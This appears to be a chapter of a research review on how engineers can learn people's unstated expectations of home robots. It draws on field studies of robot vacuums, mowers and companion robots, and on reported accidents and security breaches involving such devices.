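Five of the six changes help the robot finish its job, and only the speaker feet clearly protect something from it. This may be because owners care more about a complete run than about scratches, because scratches are harder to prevent by rearranging a room, or because people keep the robot away from anything precious.

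Some of the largest adaptations are invisible to a visitor. One owner had designed a robot-friendly house from the start. A couple who borrowed a robot for ten days began checking door sills and tight corners when they viewed apartments, and signed a lease on one that suited the robot. Because their new home will need no alterations, a researcher who toured it might not realize that the robot had influenced their choice.

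Owners who leave their homes unaltered may still be dissatisfied. Some of the Danish participants were unwilling or unable to change their homes, so they carried the robot from place to place or cleaned the awkward parts by hand. Some expectations have no physical workaround. Several of the robots had cameras, and Schneiders and colleagues were surprised that only one household had thought about the security risk. That household gave up the model it preferred and bought one without a camera. If others had the same worry but accepted the risk, inspecting their homes for changes would not have revealed it.

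### Out of sight, but under observation

Most of the Danish owners didn't want to see or hear their robots. They put the charging stations under a couch or a bed or in a corner of the garden, and ran the robots while they were out. One owner said they wanted nothing to do with theirs. Yet most households followed the robot's progress through an app or a camera. An owner whose cheap mower had no internet connection installed smart cameras pointing at the lawn.

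These two habits are compatible if people want to be free of the robot without having to wonder what it is doing. Some monitoring had a clear purpose, such as finding out that the robot was stuck, but some did not. One owner had chosen a vacuum because it could be watched from elsewhere, and was "not quite sure what I can use this for" but found it interesting. Schneiders and colleagues rule out novelty as the explanation, because people who had owned robots for years still watched them.

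Owners may be watching their robots out of curiosity, which may last for years, so an engineer who concluded that they want live video might build the wrong thing. A short message saying that the robot had finished but missed the bathroom could satisfy many of the same people without sending any pictures. The owner who put cameras on the lawn is better evidence of a real need than the owner who opened an app, because installing the cameras took money and effort.

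Some owners stayed at home while the robot cleaned instead. One never started the vacuum while out, for fear of having left something on the floor. If the robot sucked up an object in a child's room, it would stop, and "the cleaning trip is wasted". The robot could clean an empty house, but this owner gave up that advantage to avoid a failed run. Schneiders and colleagues describe several such cases as "under-trust", meaning that people rely on the robot less than its abilities justify. The term seems a little harsh for this owner, who described exactly how the robot fails.

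In 17 of the 20 shared homes, one person was always responsible for the robot. In two households, the other partner would call or text that person and ask them to start it, even though both had the app on their phones. This conflicts with Forlizzi's finding that a Roomba drew more of the family into cleaning. The results may differ partly because in 21 of the 24 Danish households, the researchers interviewed only the person who claimed the main responsibility for the robot. Of the 27 people interviewed, 22 were men.

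This also limits what we can learn from the study about preparation. The person who chooses the robot, sets it up and enjoys its app may not be the person who picks up the socks. Schneiders and colleagues don't report who cleared the floor in each home, and the partner who did might have described the trade-off differently.

### Fun, habit and wanting to tidy anyway

Maintaining a robot can be enjoyable. One Danish owner found it satisfying to clean out a completely clogged robot vacuum and see it run properly again. This owner might enjoy a self-maintaining robot slightly less, so time spent on maintenance should not always be counted as a complaint.

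In *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users*, Montalván, Shin and colleagues (2017) gave Samsung robot vacuums to four families in Peru and four in South Korea. They visited each family six times, from a week before the robot arrived until six months after. In the first month, children played with the robot and talked to it, while parents talked about it and moved objects out of its way. The playing stopped within months, but the extra work of cleaning alongside the robot and after it had finished continued, and in some cases increased.

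The families may have done the extra cleaning because the robot missed some of the dirt, but their standards may also have risen. Montalván and colleagues found that families got used to a cleaner house without noticing, and realised it only when they used the robot less for a while and saw how dirty the floor became. The researchers connect this with Cowan's history of household technology, in which machines that were supposed to save work ended up making people work more. If they are right, some of the extra cleaning came from an expectation that the robot had created. An engineer who recorded a family's standard for a clean floor before delivery would find it out of date within months.

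Other circumstances also changed how clean people wanted their homes to be. In one Korean family, the mother became pregnant and wanted a much cleaner home than the robot could manage. This family had been the fondest of the robot and had named it within minutes. After four months they planned to go back to an ordinary vacuum, but by the last visit they had decided to keep the robot. Samsung had donated the robots, so these findings call for the same caution as those from Atlanta and Switzerland, where the Roombas were also free.

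In the same study, when the robot had trouble getting around, all but one of the families suspected that they might be using it wrongly. The exception was a family with two engineers as parents. This self-doubt helps explain why people so rarely mention workarounds. If they believe the difficulty is their own fault, they are likely to move the chair and see nothing to report.

People may also have wanted a tidier home already and used the robot as a reason to get one. The fullest account of this problem is Verne's (2017) working paper *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming*, a study of her own experience. She and her husband used a robot lawnmower, which they named Roberto, in their Norwegian garden from 2014 to 2016. Any owner of this kind of mower has to lay a boundary wire, so doing that was not a workaround, but a great deal of other work followed.

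The mower kept stopping on a slope near an old tree stump. Verne had planned to put flower pots on the stump, but the couple had it ground out, carted off the debris and sowed new grass. In apple season, she checked the lawn for fallen fruit before work, after work and, if possible, before bed, because an apple caught in the blades could stop the mower. They used the trampoline less. Each time the mower crashed, somebody had to go out, enter a code and restart it, which took about two minutes. If nobody was home, the mower stood still for hours.

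Her picking up the apples is easy to interpret with the four questions. She did it to prevent a breakdown, and she evidently wanted the mower to run without supervision. It would be strange to collect apples three times a day for any other reason. She had expected to spend some hours on installation, but the daily tasks were far more work than she had foreseen. She writes that she sometimes felt as if she were working for the mower.

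The stump is harder to interpret, and Verne asks how she could know whether the couple were clearing the garden for the mower or using the mower to make themselves clear the garden. Her tastes also changed. She had wanted a varied garden with small surprises, but after living with the mower she no longer found a set of stone steps charming, because they kept it off a lower patch of grass. She was also less inclined to protect a sapling in its path.

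If the person who did the work can't be sure of her own motives, a visiting researcher should be cautious about inferring them from a missing stump. But she recorded the plan for the flower pots, which is the strongest evidence that the mower prompted the change. Someone who first visited the garden in 2016 would have seen a smooth lawn and no sign that anyone had wanted anything else there.

A change that helps the robot can also benefit its owner. In the British study described below, one household stopped leaving clothes on the bedroom floor and was pleased about it. An engineer shouldn't count that tidying as a burden, or at least not all of it. The engineer could ask the household whether they would go back to the old habit if the robot could drive around the clothes.

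### Counting the minutes

Vrain and colleagues measured how much time a robot vacuum saves. They followed ten households in and around Oxford for 15 to 18 months. None had used a robot vacuum before. Each household first kept a diary of all its floor cleaning for 30 days. It then had the robot for another 30 days, while people kept recording their own cleaning and the app logged the robot's. The researchers explained safety and set-up but deliberately didn't say how or when to use the machine. More than a year after the trial, they interviewed everyone again and asked about the previous seven days.

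During the trial, total cleaning time rose by 189%, but people spent 45% less time cleaning by hand, a drop of about 24 minutes a week. The weekly averages below are calculated from the starting figures and percentage changes that Vrain and colleagues report.

| | Before the robot | During the trial | Over a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanings per week, by anyone | 6 | about 8 | just under 6 |
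| Total cleaning time | 52 minutes | about 150 minutes | about 75 minutes |
| Cleaning by hand | 52 minutes | about 28 minutes | about 36 minutes |

Most households let the robot do the cleaning but kept control of when and where it cleaned. Only one used the robot's scheduling, with two runs a day. Seven spent less than an hour in the app over the 30 days, mostly to start the robot or check its route. By the last interview, two of the six households still using a robot had stopped using the app and pressed the button instead. One participant would carry the robot into a room, start it and shut the door, then take it back to its base because it couldn't get there by itself.

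People gave reasons for this, including spontaneity and flexibility. They closed a door instead of setting a cleaning zone, and pressed the button when they wanted the robot to run instead of setting a schedule. These households cared enough about where and when the robot ran to decide each time, but an engineer who looked only at the app's settings would find them nearly empty and might assume the households didn't care.

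The 24 minutes cover only time spent cleaning floors. They leave out preparation and supervision, and several participants thought these had used up much of the gain. One parent of a toddler reported spending the same amount of time as before, because of the extra tidying. Another participant spent more than two hours in one week watching the robot get stuck and standing by to untangle rugs from its rollers. That household had recorded three minutes of floor cleaning a week before the robot came, so the supervision took as long as 40 weeks of its old routine. (Standing by is not the same as working, but nobody had bought a robot in order to stand by.)

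Nobody timed the preparation, so whether it cancelled the saving is unknown. It is possible to work out how much would have been enough. Let $S$ be the minutes of cleaning saved per week, $n$ the number of robot runs per week, and $m$ the weekly minutes spent on the robot in other ways, such as supervising it. The saving disappears when the extra preparation per run reaches

$$p = \frac{S - m}{n}.$$

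If a household saves 24 minutes a week over roughly eight cleanings and does no other work for the robot, $p$ is three minutes. That is about enough time to pick up some toys and put the dining chairs on the table. A household that did this before every run would have saved no time overall.

That figure is probably too strict in one respect, because the eight weekly cleanings include quick sweeps that people did themselves. With five robot runs, the limit rises to nearly five minutes. The family with the toddler had cut its own cleaning from 63 minutes a week to nine, and the robot did four of its 11 weekly cleanings. For them the limit was 54 divided by four, or 13.5 minutes per run. If the parent was right that no time had been saved, the family spent about that long preparing for each run. This is conceivable with a toddler, though the parent's impression may have been less accurate than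 the diary.

Other work with the robot, such as using its app, lowers the limit. *Energy Demand Detectives*, Vrain and Wilson's poster about the same homes, puts average app time at 24 minutes in the first week and 15 in the fourth. In the first week, the app alone took as long as the robot saved in an average week of the trial. In the fourth week, when the robot ran five times, less than two minutes of preparation per run would have used up the remaining time saved. However, a few households account for most of the app time, so a typical home was better off than the average.

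Only the preparation that a robot adds should count against the time it saves. People also move chairs before using an ordinary vacuum, and toys have to be picked up eventually anyway. Vrain and colleagues found that most participants' sense of the time they had saved broadly matched the recorded fall in manual cleaning, which would be odd if preparation had regularly cancelled the savings. Several households also became more efficient. The one that stopped leaving clothes on the floor fixed its bedside tables to the walls, which took some effort once but made every later run easier.

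One member of that household also filled the spare time with chores, cleaning the skirting boards and dusting the corners while the robot worked, because clean floors made the stairs and other areas look dirty. The poster likewise reports that expectations of cleanliness rose during the trial.

At the last interview, people were cleaning by hand for about 16 minutes a week less than before the trial. The robot can't account for all of this drop, because four of the ten households were no longer using one, and some of those were also cleaning less than before the trial. Asking people to recall only the past seven days could also miss the thorough clean that some families do about once a month.

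### Whether owners think the work is worth it

None of the Danish participants considered the exchange bad. Schneiders and colleagues conclude that the kind of work may matter more than the amount, because even owners who had to carry the robot to another floor preferred that to vacuuming. This is a fair objection to the calculation above, which treats all minutes alike. If a minute of picking up toys is half as unpleasant as a minute of vacuuming, a household could spend six minutes per run picking up toys, instead of three, before feeling worse off.

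The unanimity is less convincing because the researchers recruited participants through friends, flyers, other participants and several Facebook groups for robot owners. People who had tried a robot, grown tired of clearing the floor and sold it would have had little reason to belong to such a group. Several participants had owned robots for four years or more. The three households that borrowed a robot avoid this problem, but they had it for only ten days, and in the Swiss study even the people who later gave up were using their robots daily at two weeks.

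The British trial offers somewhat better support for the owners' view. Five of the ten households won a robot in a prize draw at the end, and four of the other five bought the same model. The buyers had just spent a month clearing floors for it, so they knew the work involved. Yet when the researchers came back, three of the nine households that owned a robot were not using it. The reasons were renovation, a house move and a malfunction, so these households had not clearly rejected the work, but their experience does show that keeping the robot in use depends on a home staying more or less as it was.

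Hardly any of these studies include people who refuse the exchange from the start. In *Lessons from a Lawn-Mowing Robot*, Stern found that a robot mower cut as well as a person and more quietly, but she decided against getting one, partly because it was slow and partly because she would have had to rewire her backyard. Robots, she wrote, "should fit right in". The man in Atlanta who wouldn't clear his wires felt much the same. An engineer who studied only contented owners would learn how much preparation people can tolerate but would miss the customers who refuse to do any.

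Even contented owners were comparing the robot with vacuuming by hand. They preferred clearing the floor to vacuuming it, but they might still prefer a robot that needs no clearing. Several of the Danish households left the room or paused the television when the vacuum started, and they said they wanted the robot to do more of the adapting.

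## Finding expectations in accidents and breakdowns

Workarounds reveal expectations that people have already learned to protect, but an accident can reveal one that neither the owner nor an interviewer would have thought to mention, such as that the robot shouldn't break a mirror.

### Five questions about an accident

An engineer can analyse an accident by asking what somebody told the robot to do, what it did, whether it met its stated objective, and what that objective left out. The engineer can also ask whether the cause was the robot's sensing, its ability, or the way its task was specified.

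To answer the last question, the engineer can start with the earlier test of whether a complete objective would have prevented the accident. If it wouldn't have, the cause was either sensing or ability. It was sensing if the robot couldn't detect what mattered, and ability if the robot could detect it but couldn't do anything about it. As with the cables in Atlanta, the answer depends on the robot's equipment.

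A robot that caused harm while doing exactly what somebody told it to do had an incomplete objective. If it also failed at its own job, as the Danish mower did when it shredded a towel and then stopped, it may need better hardware too. When the maker has released a fix, we can compare it with the missing expectation, since many fixes cover little more than the accident that prompted them.

### Pet waste

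In 2016, an Arkansas family's puppy defecated on the living-room rug shortly before the family's Roomba started its nightly run at 1:30 a.m. According to KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*, the father, Jesse Newton, woke at about three because his four-year-old had climbed into bed smelling of dog feces.

The family had scheduled the robot to clean every night at 1:30. It started on time, drove into dog waste and spread it across the floor. It followed all its instructions but left the floor much dirtier than before. Its objective contained no rule about dog waste, but the missing expectation is broader, something like "stop if carrying on will make the floor worse". The accident happened because the robot did not sense the waste, as in the similar accident in Florida.

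Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba admit that it smears shit around* quotes an iRobot spokesman as saying "we see this a lot". The company generally advised people not to schedule runs if their dogs might defecate indoors. This would have worked, but owners could no longer have had the robot clean while everyone was asleep. In effect, iRobot left owners to plan around an expectation that the robot didn't meet.

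Five years later, iRobot offered a technical fix by launching the Roomba j7+, which uses a camera to recognise obstacles (LBC, *iRobot guarantees new autonomous robotic vacuum cleaner will avoid pet accidents*, 2021). iRobot trained the software on hundreds of thousands of images of real, fake and simulated pet waste, according to Futurism's *Poop Patrol*, and also taught it to avoid power cables. The company promised a new robot to any owner whose j7+ failed to avoid pet waste.

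The terms of that promise covered only part of the expectation. For the original j7, they covered solid waste from cats and dogs but excluded vomit, hairballs, anything else that wasn't solid, and waste from other animals. iRobot's current terms for Australia and New Zealand list ten models, with the same exclusions. Neither version pays for cleaning or replacing a carpet. The current terms also void the promise if the owner runs the robot without the avoidance feature, which turns on when they set the robot up in the app, so an owner who unpacks the robot and just presses the button isn't covered.

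The fix therefore covers far more than the one puppy's accident in Arkansas, but it doesn't fully meet the wider expectation. A dog with an upset stomach is probably more likely than a healthy one to soil a rug at night, and the terms exclude that kind of mess. The robot may still avoid some of the excluded messes, since a guarantee usually covers less than the product can do. But if it fails, the owner gets a clean robot, and most families would worry at least as much about the rug.

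### A nap on the floor

In early 2015 a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, lay down for a nap on the floor while her robot vacuum was running, and it sucked in her hair. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* reports that she looked for the power switch but couldn't stop the machine, and phoned emergency services. Four firefighters freed her, and she lost some hair.

Hair is a large part of what a vacuum is supposed to pick up, but the robot's objective did not exclude hair still attached to a person. A robot of that time would have struggled to tell the difference, so the first part of the accident was a failure of sensing.

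It is harder to excuse that the robot kept running for more than a minute after it caught her, as reported in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015). A robot doesn't have to recognise hair to stop when something is holding its brush, and a switch that a person lying beside it can find doesn't require any sensors. This part looks like a failure of specification. The woman expected to be able to turn the robot off, a wish so basic that hardly anyone would mention it when buying a vacuum.

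CBS News adds that many middle-aged and elderly Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, and that Western beds became widely available there only in the 1990s. Designers who sleep in beds could easily assume that anything on the floor is dirt or furniture. A few visits to Korean homes might have corrected that assumption before someone had to call the fire brigade.

iRobot told Crowe that the robot wasn't one of its models, and CBS News doesn't name the maker, so there is no official fix to judge. Two possible ones differ a lot in scope. Teaching the robot to recognise a sleeping person would cover this case, while making it stop whenever its brush meets unusual resistance would also help with scarves, cables and the tails of pets.

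### Who sees the pictures

A robot has to be trained on pictures of real floors to recognise cables and dog waste. iRobot collected some of these pictures with test versions of the Roomba J series, which includes the j7+, and this led to a different kind of accident.

iRobot sent images from testers' homes to Scale AI, which hires contractors to label the objects in them. In a 2020 project, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they talked about their work. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a minor. Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* traces the images from the homes to iRobot's servers, then to the labellers, and then to Facebook and Discord.

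The robots recorded the homes as intended, and the testers knew about the cameras. Their unstated expectations concerned the people who would handle the images afterwards. After MIT Technology Review broke the story in December 2022, nearly a dozen testers came forward, and the magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports what they had assumed. One thought the company would look at the video only if there was a problem. Another expected some human review, but much less of it. Several in the United States did not know their data would go abroad. A tester who worked in IT for a bank had understood that somebody would tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but even he objected to storage that let a contractor export the images.

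Some testers had only skimmed the consent forms, but reading them closely wouldn't have helped much. The forms allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection", but the copies that testers gave the magazine never mentioned that this involves other people looking at the pictures. According to iRobot, its agreement also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the rooms, including children, which is a lot to ask of a family. One person signed on behalf of everyone in the home.

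iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI soon after the magazine asked about the images. That dealt with one contractor. Colin Angle, then the chief executive, defended the use of such images as necessary for training and stressed that they came from paid testers and employees, not customers. Neither response addresses the wider expectation that strangers won't see inside the home.

This was a specification failure in the service behind the robot, since a better sensor would not have prevented it. It also came from trying to meet other expectations. Engineers wanted more pictures of homes to protect cables and rugs, and every additional picture could leak. An engineer who adds a missing expectation to the objective should check how meeting it will affect the others.

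### Strangers at the controls

In 2024 Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like snippets of a voice coming from his Ecovacs robot vacuum. The app showed that someone outside his household was using the live camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the robot. It began moving again almost immediately, and the voice shouted racist abuse at his family. He put the robot in the garage and never turned it on again, as Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) recounts.

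Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other websites. Malwarebytes objected that a password alone shouldn't have been enough, because the camera also required a four-digit code. However, only the phone app checked the code, so an intruder with some technical knowledge could tell the server that the code was correct. Two researchers had demonstrated this in 2023, and one of them said that Ecovacs' repair was insufficient. The company promised another update for November 2024.

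Swenson learned that his robot vacuum had been hacked because the hacker wanted him to know. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* quotes an owner who concluded that the incident could have been worse, as it would have been if the hacker had stayed quiet.

A case in early 2026 shows that such access can go unnoticed. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other robots in 24 countries. Azdoufal reported the flaw, but Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal could have watched through the robots' cameras, listened through their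 microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes.

DJI told Popular Science (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*) that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates in February. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at the time that the flaw was not yet fully fixed.

The robots were working normally when they obeyed commands that appeared to come from their owners. Owners expect that only people the household has let in can see through the robot or drive it. Most never say so, but both makers clearly knew, since Ecovacs used a code and DJI a token. The design already included the full wish and the systems failed to carry it out, so by the rough test from the start, these are unusual cases that count as failures of ability. The lesson for engineers is to test a protection as an attacker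 would, rather than consider it done once it is in the specification.

Both makers fixed the specific security flaw. A physical shutter over the camera would come closer to meeting the wider expectation, because it would keep strangers from seeing into the home even if the server's security failed. But strangers could still listen through the microphone, and owners who like to check on the robot from work might not accept a shutter.

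### Robots that outlive their servers

Vorwerk, a German company, closed its subsidiary Neato Robotics in 2023 and promised to keep the servers for Neato's robot vacuums running for five more years, but it switched them off in October 2025. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) attributes the shutdown to security standards that had risen since 2023 and that the old system could no longer meet. This argument is plausible after the Ecovacs and DJI cases, but the shutdown protected users' expectation of security by giving up their expectation that the service would last.

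After the cloud service shut down, the robots' motors and sensors worked as well as before, and owners could still press the button to start cleaning the whole house. But they could no longer control the robot from the app, set a schedule or use the map, as heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* reports. Anyone who had relied on the map to keep the robot out of a room presumably had to go back to shutting the door.

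The unstated expectation was that a robot will keep doing what it did when its owner bought it, for as long as the hardware lasts. People take this for granted with a washing machine. Neato had even promised its customers five years, which they probably read as a minimum. The cause was a gap in the specification, which did not require the map and the schedule to work without a server.

Almost 4,700 people signed a petition asking Vorwerk to restore the service, publish the software, or at least let the robots connect to independent systems such as Home Assistant. The second and third requests come close to the wider expectation, because either would have let owners keep the robots running without Vorwerk. The company considered publishing the software but decided against it for the time being, citing intellectual property and overlap with its other products.

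In April 2026 Vorwerk offered some Neato owners a free new vacuum. According to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, they must live in Europe, have bought their robot since May 2023 and have actively used its online features. The offer is generous to those owners, but it excludes anyone who bought the same robot before May 2023.

How much the closure matters depends on how people use the robot. In the study by Vrain and colleagues, owners who had stopped using the app and just pressed the button would have lost very little. Owners of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, faced losing the use of it entirely. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that when Moxie's maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, it expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. The closure would have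 mattered much less if the robot had relied less on the server. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* describes an attempt to keep the robots running without the company.

### What people want from a robot that has failed

Accidents also raise the question of whether the robot should then ask for help, try something else, explain itself or stop.

*Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) tested a robot's requests for help in a laboratory in Vienna. Thirty-eight people worked in pairs to build Lego models while the robot carried bricks and instructions between them. A hidden operator steered the robot. In the second of three rounds, every other trip went wrong. The robot said it was lost, couldn't reach the person or had got stuck, and it asked for a push.

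The participants answered all 112 requests, though one pair first called in the experimenter, who told them to follow the robot's instructions. In 90% of cases, the person who helped was the one who had given the last command. Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from about 3.7 to 3.4 out of 5 in the faulty round and then recovered. The drop was not statistically significant, which Bajones and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Any harm to the robot's reputation was too small to detect with 38 people, so the study doesn't show that failures are harmless.

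The participants' complete willingness to help is less impressive given that they were being paid, had nothing else to do and couldn't finish their task otherwise. Even so, the requests soon annoyed them. Each pair got one roughly every three and a half minutes during the faulty round, which lasted about 20 minutes. At home, people may be busy with dinner when the robot needs help, and the person who gave the last command may have set a schedule weeks ago and gone to work.

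In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) showed 162 people short stories online about a robot that couldn't do what its user had asked and chose an alternative, which they call a repair. Approval depended heavily on what the alternative was. The table covers five of the six stories.

| The request | The obstacle | What the robot did instead | Found it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the groceries on the counter | Somebody else had put the counter off limits | Used the kitchen table | 11% |
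| Bring a drink | The user didn't say which | Chose one from past habits | 18% |
| Clean the kitchen table | Somebody else was using it | Cleaned the counter, going by the user's routine | 37% |
| Fill a vase with flowers from the yard | It couldn't get outside | Emptied another vase | 52% |
| Walk the dogs | It wasn't physically able to | Opened the back door for them | 65% |

In the unpopular stories, the repair itself violated an unstated expectation, such as keeping the doors shut or not studying people's habits. A robot that improvises after a failure can easily cause another.

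Explanations made a large difference. When the robot did nothing and explained nothing, 25% of responses called its behaviour appropriate. This rose to 48% when it tried an alternative and named the type of problem, and to 77% when it took the same action but gave reasons for both the problem and its choice. Designers can therefore win more approval by improving a robot's explanations, but that approval can go to an action that is no better than before.

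Lee and colleagues then brought in 24 people, who saw similar failures on storyboards and questioned a physical robot about them. Most wanted the robot to stop and tell them when safety was at risk. When the worst outcome was extra work, they wanted it to try if the possible damage was small and to call for help if it was large. They were more relaxed about privacy than the Roomba testers, provided that they knew what the robot was doing and kept control. The testers had neither that knowledge nor that control. Half of the eight people who discussed privacy would let the robot act alone within limits they had set beforehand. Such limits would help only with wishes people already know they have.

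The participants were also judging imagined homes, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such stories are a weaker guide than real experience. A bigger limitation of both studies is that their robots detected that something had gone wrong. The Roomba in Arkansas didn't, so it couldn't ask for help or explain what had happened, and it would have reported a successful run.

Both also predate the general-purpose robots that entered homes in 2025 and 2026, and there is little later evidence from homes. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) examined how Embodied announced its robot's end and how users responded online. They found that the company left parents to deal with the technical problems and their children's feelings, and to explain what was happening. Because the loss was permanent, a request for a push would not have helped these families. They recommend that makers plan a robot's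 last days as carefully as its first.

### How much a rare accident can show

Accidents that reach the news are rare and unrepresentative, so they can't show how often robots violate an expectation. But a single accident is enough to show that the expectation exists, because somebody minded when the robot violated it.

An accident also doesn't always show that other people share the expectation. In the hair case they almost certainly do, since nobody needs an explanation of why the woman was upset. The image leak is less clear-cut. The testers agreed that the pictures should never have reached social media, but they disagreed about whether strangers should have been labelling them. An engineer would need to ask many more people before treating the objection to labelling as widely shared.

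The available numbers are little help in estimating how often these incidents happen. iRobot said "a lot" without giving a figure, and the company hears about failures but not about uneventful nights. The figure of 7,000 Romo vacuums is a count of exposed devices, not of homes that anybody spied on. No count includes intrusions that nobody noticed.

Rare accidents can still deserve an engineer's attention. If one robot in a million has an accident each year, the vacuums shipped in 2025 alone will have about 24 accidents a year, and a few may be much worse than losing a handful of hair.

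Headline counts are a poor guide to which problems to fix first, because reporters choose accidents that are funny or alarming. Newspapers would not have covered the stalled mower in Verne's garden, for example, no matter how often someone had to restart it.

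## Studying companion, care and general-purpose robots at home

A robot vacuum or lawnmower can go wrong in where it drives, what it runs into and when it makes a noise. A robot that talks also has to speak at the right moment, in the right tone and language, and to the right person. One that fetches things has to pick out the object its user means and carry it without spilling or breaking it. If a robot touches someone, that person will have expectations about force, speed and distance, and these can change from one minute to the next. The six kinds of expectation still cover all of this, but each covers many more cases than it does for vacuums and lawnmowers.

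Workarounds are also harder for researchers to find. The owner of a robot vacuum can lift it over a door sill or shut it in a room. People who need a robot to feed them usually can't do either, so a caregiver has to, or they change something less visible, such as the words they use. A researcher who toured the home looking for raised couches would miss both the caregiver's help and the change in wording.

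### A talking rabbit in 70 homes

The largest of these home studies, *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017), placed 70 robots in homes for six months and collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning them. The robot was the Karotz, a fairly simple 30-centimetre plastic rabbit with movable ears and an internet connection. It read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases.

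People's reasons for giving up the robot changed over time. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and useful for them to keep it. Someone who gives up in the second week because the weather forecast won't install never finds out whether a spoken forecast is useful. An engineer who hears only from people who quit early will therefore learn about setup problems and boredom, because complaints about usefulness take months to emerge.

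For *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), the same three researchers interviewed 21 of the participants before the robot came and on the day it arrived, but only 18 of them after two weeks, 13 after two months and seven after six months. They attribute the dropout to a gap between what people had expected and what the robot could do. Nearly half of those interviewed at two months had dropped out by six months, which supports the conclusion from the Swiss vacuum diaries that two months is too short.

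The shrinking group also makes people's opinions harder to interpret. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, which covers the same 70 robots, links the late recovery in their ratings to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. But de Graaf and colleagues also note that the people they interviewed at two months were more positive because those who rejected the robot had left. Suppose 14 people rate a robot 3 out of 7 and seven others rate it 6, for an average of 4. If the 14 stop answering, the average rises to 6, although nobody has changed their mind. Some of the late recovery may have happened this way.

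Most of the seven who remained said they valued the robot's company more than its practical functions, which surprised the researchers. People who wanted a useful device had mostly left by then, so those who remained were the ones who enjoyed having a robot rabbit at home. This finding need not conflict with the advice that usefulness keeps people, since the two come from different groups. A sample of seven is too small to show which group is larger among buyers.

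Some findings from the vacuum studies recurred with the rabbit. Its noise at night annoyed one man until he learned how to silence it. He also used its camera from work to check that everything was all right at home, much as the Danish owners followed their vacuums. Unlike the vacuums, the rabbit didn't move, so nobody had to rearrange furniture for it.

The robot rabbit spoke no Dutch, although the study took place in the Netherlands, so the researchers recruited only people who could manage in English or German. Most people would take for granted that a talking device speaks their language. Recruiting this way made the study possible, but it excluded anyone who would have given up on the first day because the robot didn't speak Dutch. One participant still tried to work out how to make it say things in Dutch.

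People develop other expectations only after living with a companion robot for a long time. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. When the team replaced one person's robot with a commercial unit that looked the same, the count of days since it was first switched on restarted, and the person was confused. The other participants noticed no difference between the models. The person who was confused evidently expected to have the same companion as before, not just a working replacement. Interviewers would struggle to draw out that expectation before the robot arrived.

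Attachment can also keep a robot in the home after its job is over. *The robot that stayed* returned to families who had hosted a reading robot for a young child in 2021 and examined how affection and symbolic meaning helped keep it there. Older adults in *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* said guilt was one of the things that affected how much they used their robots. A log of daily conversations would not distinguish the chats people enjoyed from those they felt they owed the robot.

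### A family writes down what it wants

The reminder robot in *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of how much careful questioning can reveal. Before building anything, the researchers spent 60 to 90 minutes in each of ten homes. Families chose about five routines, such as brushing teeth before bed, explained how each one worked, and then acted out the robot's part, moving through the house and deciding what it should do. The resulting plans specified the time, the place, the family member and what had to be happening before the robot spoke. Most families wanted a short time window for each reminder, so that the robot would neither miss the right moment nor give a reminder that no longer mattered.

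Eight of the families then hosted the robot, a wheeled Temi with a screen, for about four days. It drove to preset places and took pictures. If software in the home detected a person or a relevant object, a larger model in the cloud checked whether the scene matched the plan. These families received 77 reminders, or two to three per family per day. The robot gave 49 of them unprompted, and people got the other 28 by checking the screen.

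Even these plans left out a lot. One family ate on the patio for several evenings, where the robot could not remind them to put their phones away. In another, the daughter fell ill and her bedtime changed. Five of the eight families departed from their normal schedule within the four days. The robot also made mistakes. It judged a tidy playroom to be messy because of a closed door, and it told a boy to mind his screen time while he was reading a book with a friend. The boy thought this was funny, but a four-day study can't show whether he might have found it less funny after several months.

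The most serious failures involved charging. In four of the eight homes, the robot failed to return to its charger properly and the battery ran out without anyone noticing. In a fifth, a technical problem kept it on the charger for the whole stay. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lack of any alert may have frustrated people more than the failures themselves, since it could be a long time before anyone realised that the robot needed help. Verne's lawnmower also stood still for hours when nobody was home, but people can see uncut grass. If a robot fails to give a reminder, the family may not notice and may forget whatever it was about.

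Parents in most of the families liked leaving the nagging to the robot, and several said their children took reminders better from it. One boy, however, spent most of his screen time on his iPad upstairs in his room instead of in the living room as usual, possibly to get away from the reminders, since the robot couldn't climb stairs. In the vacuum studies, people rearranged their homes to help the robot. An engineer applying the four questions about workarounds here would also need to consider whether someone had changed their habits to avoid it.

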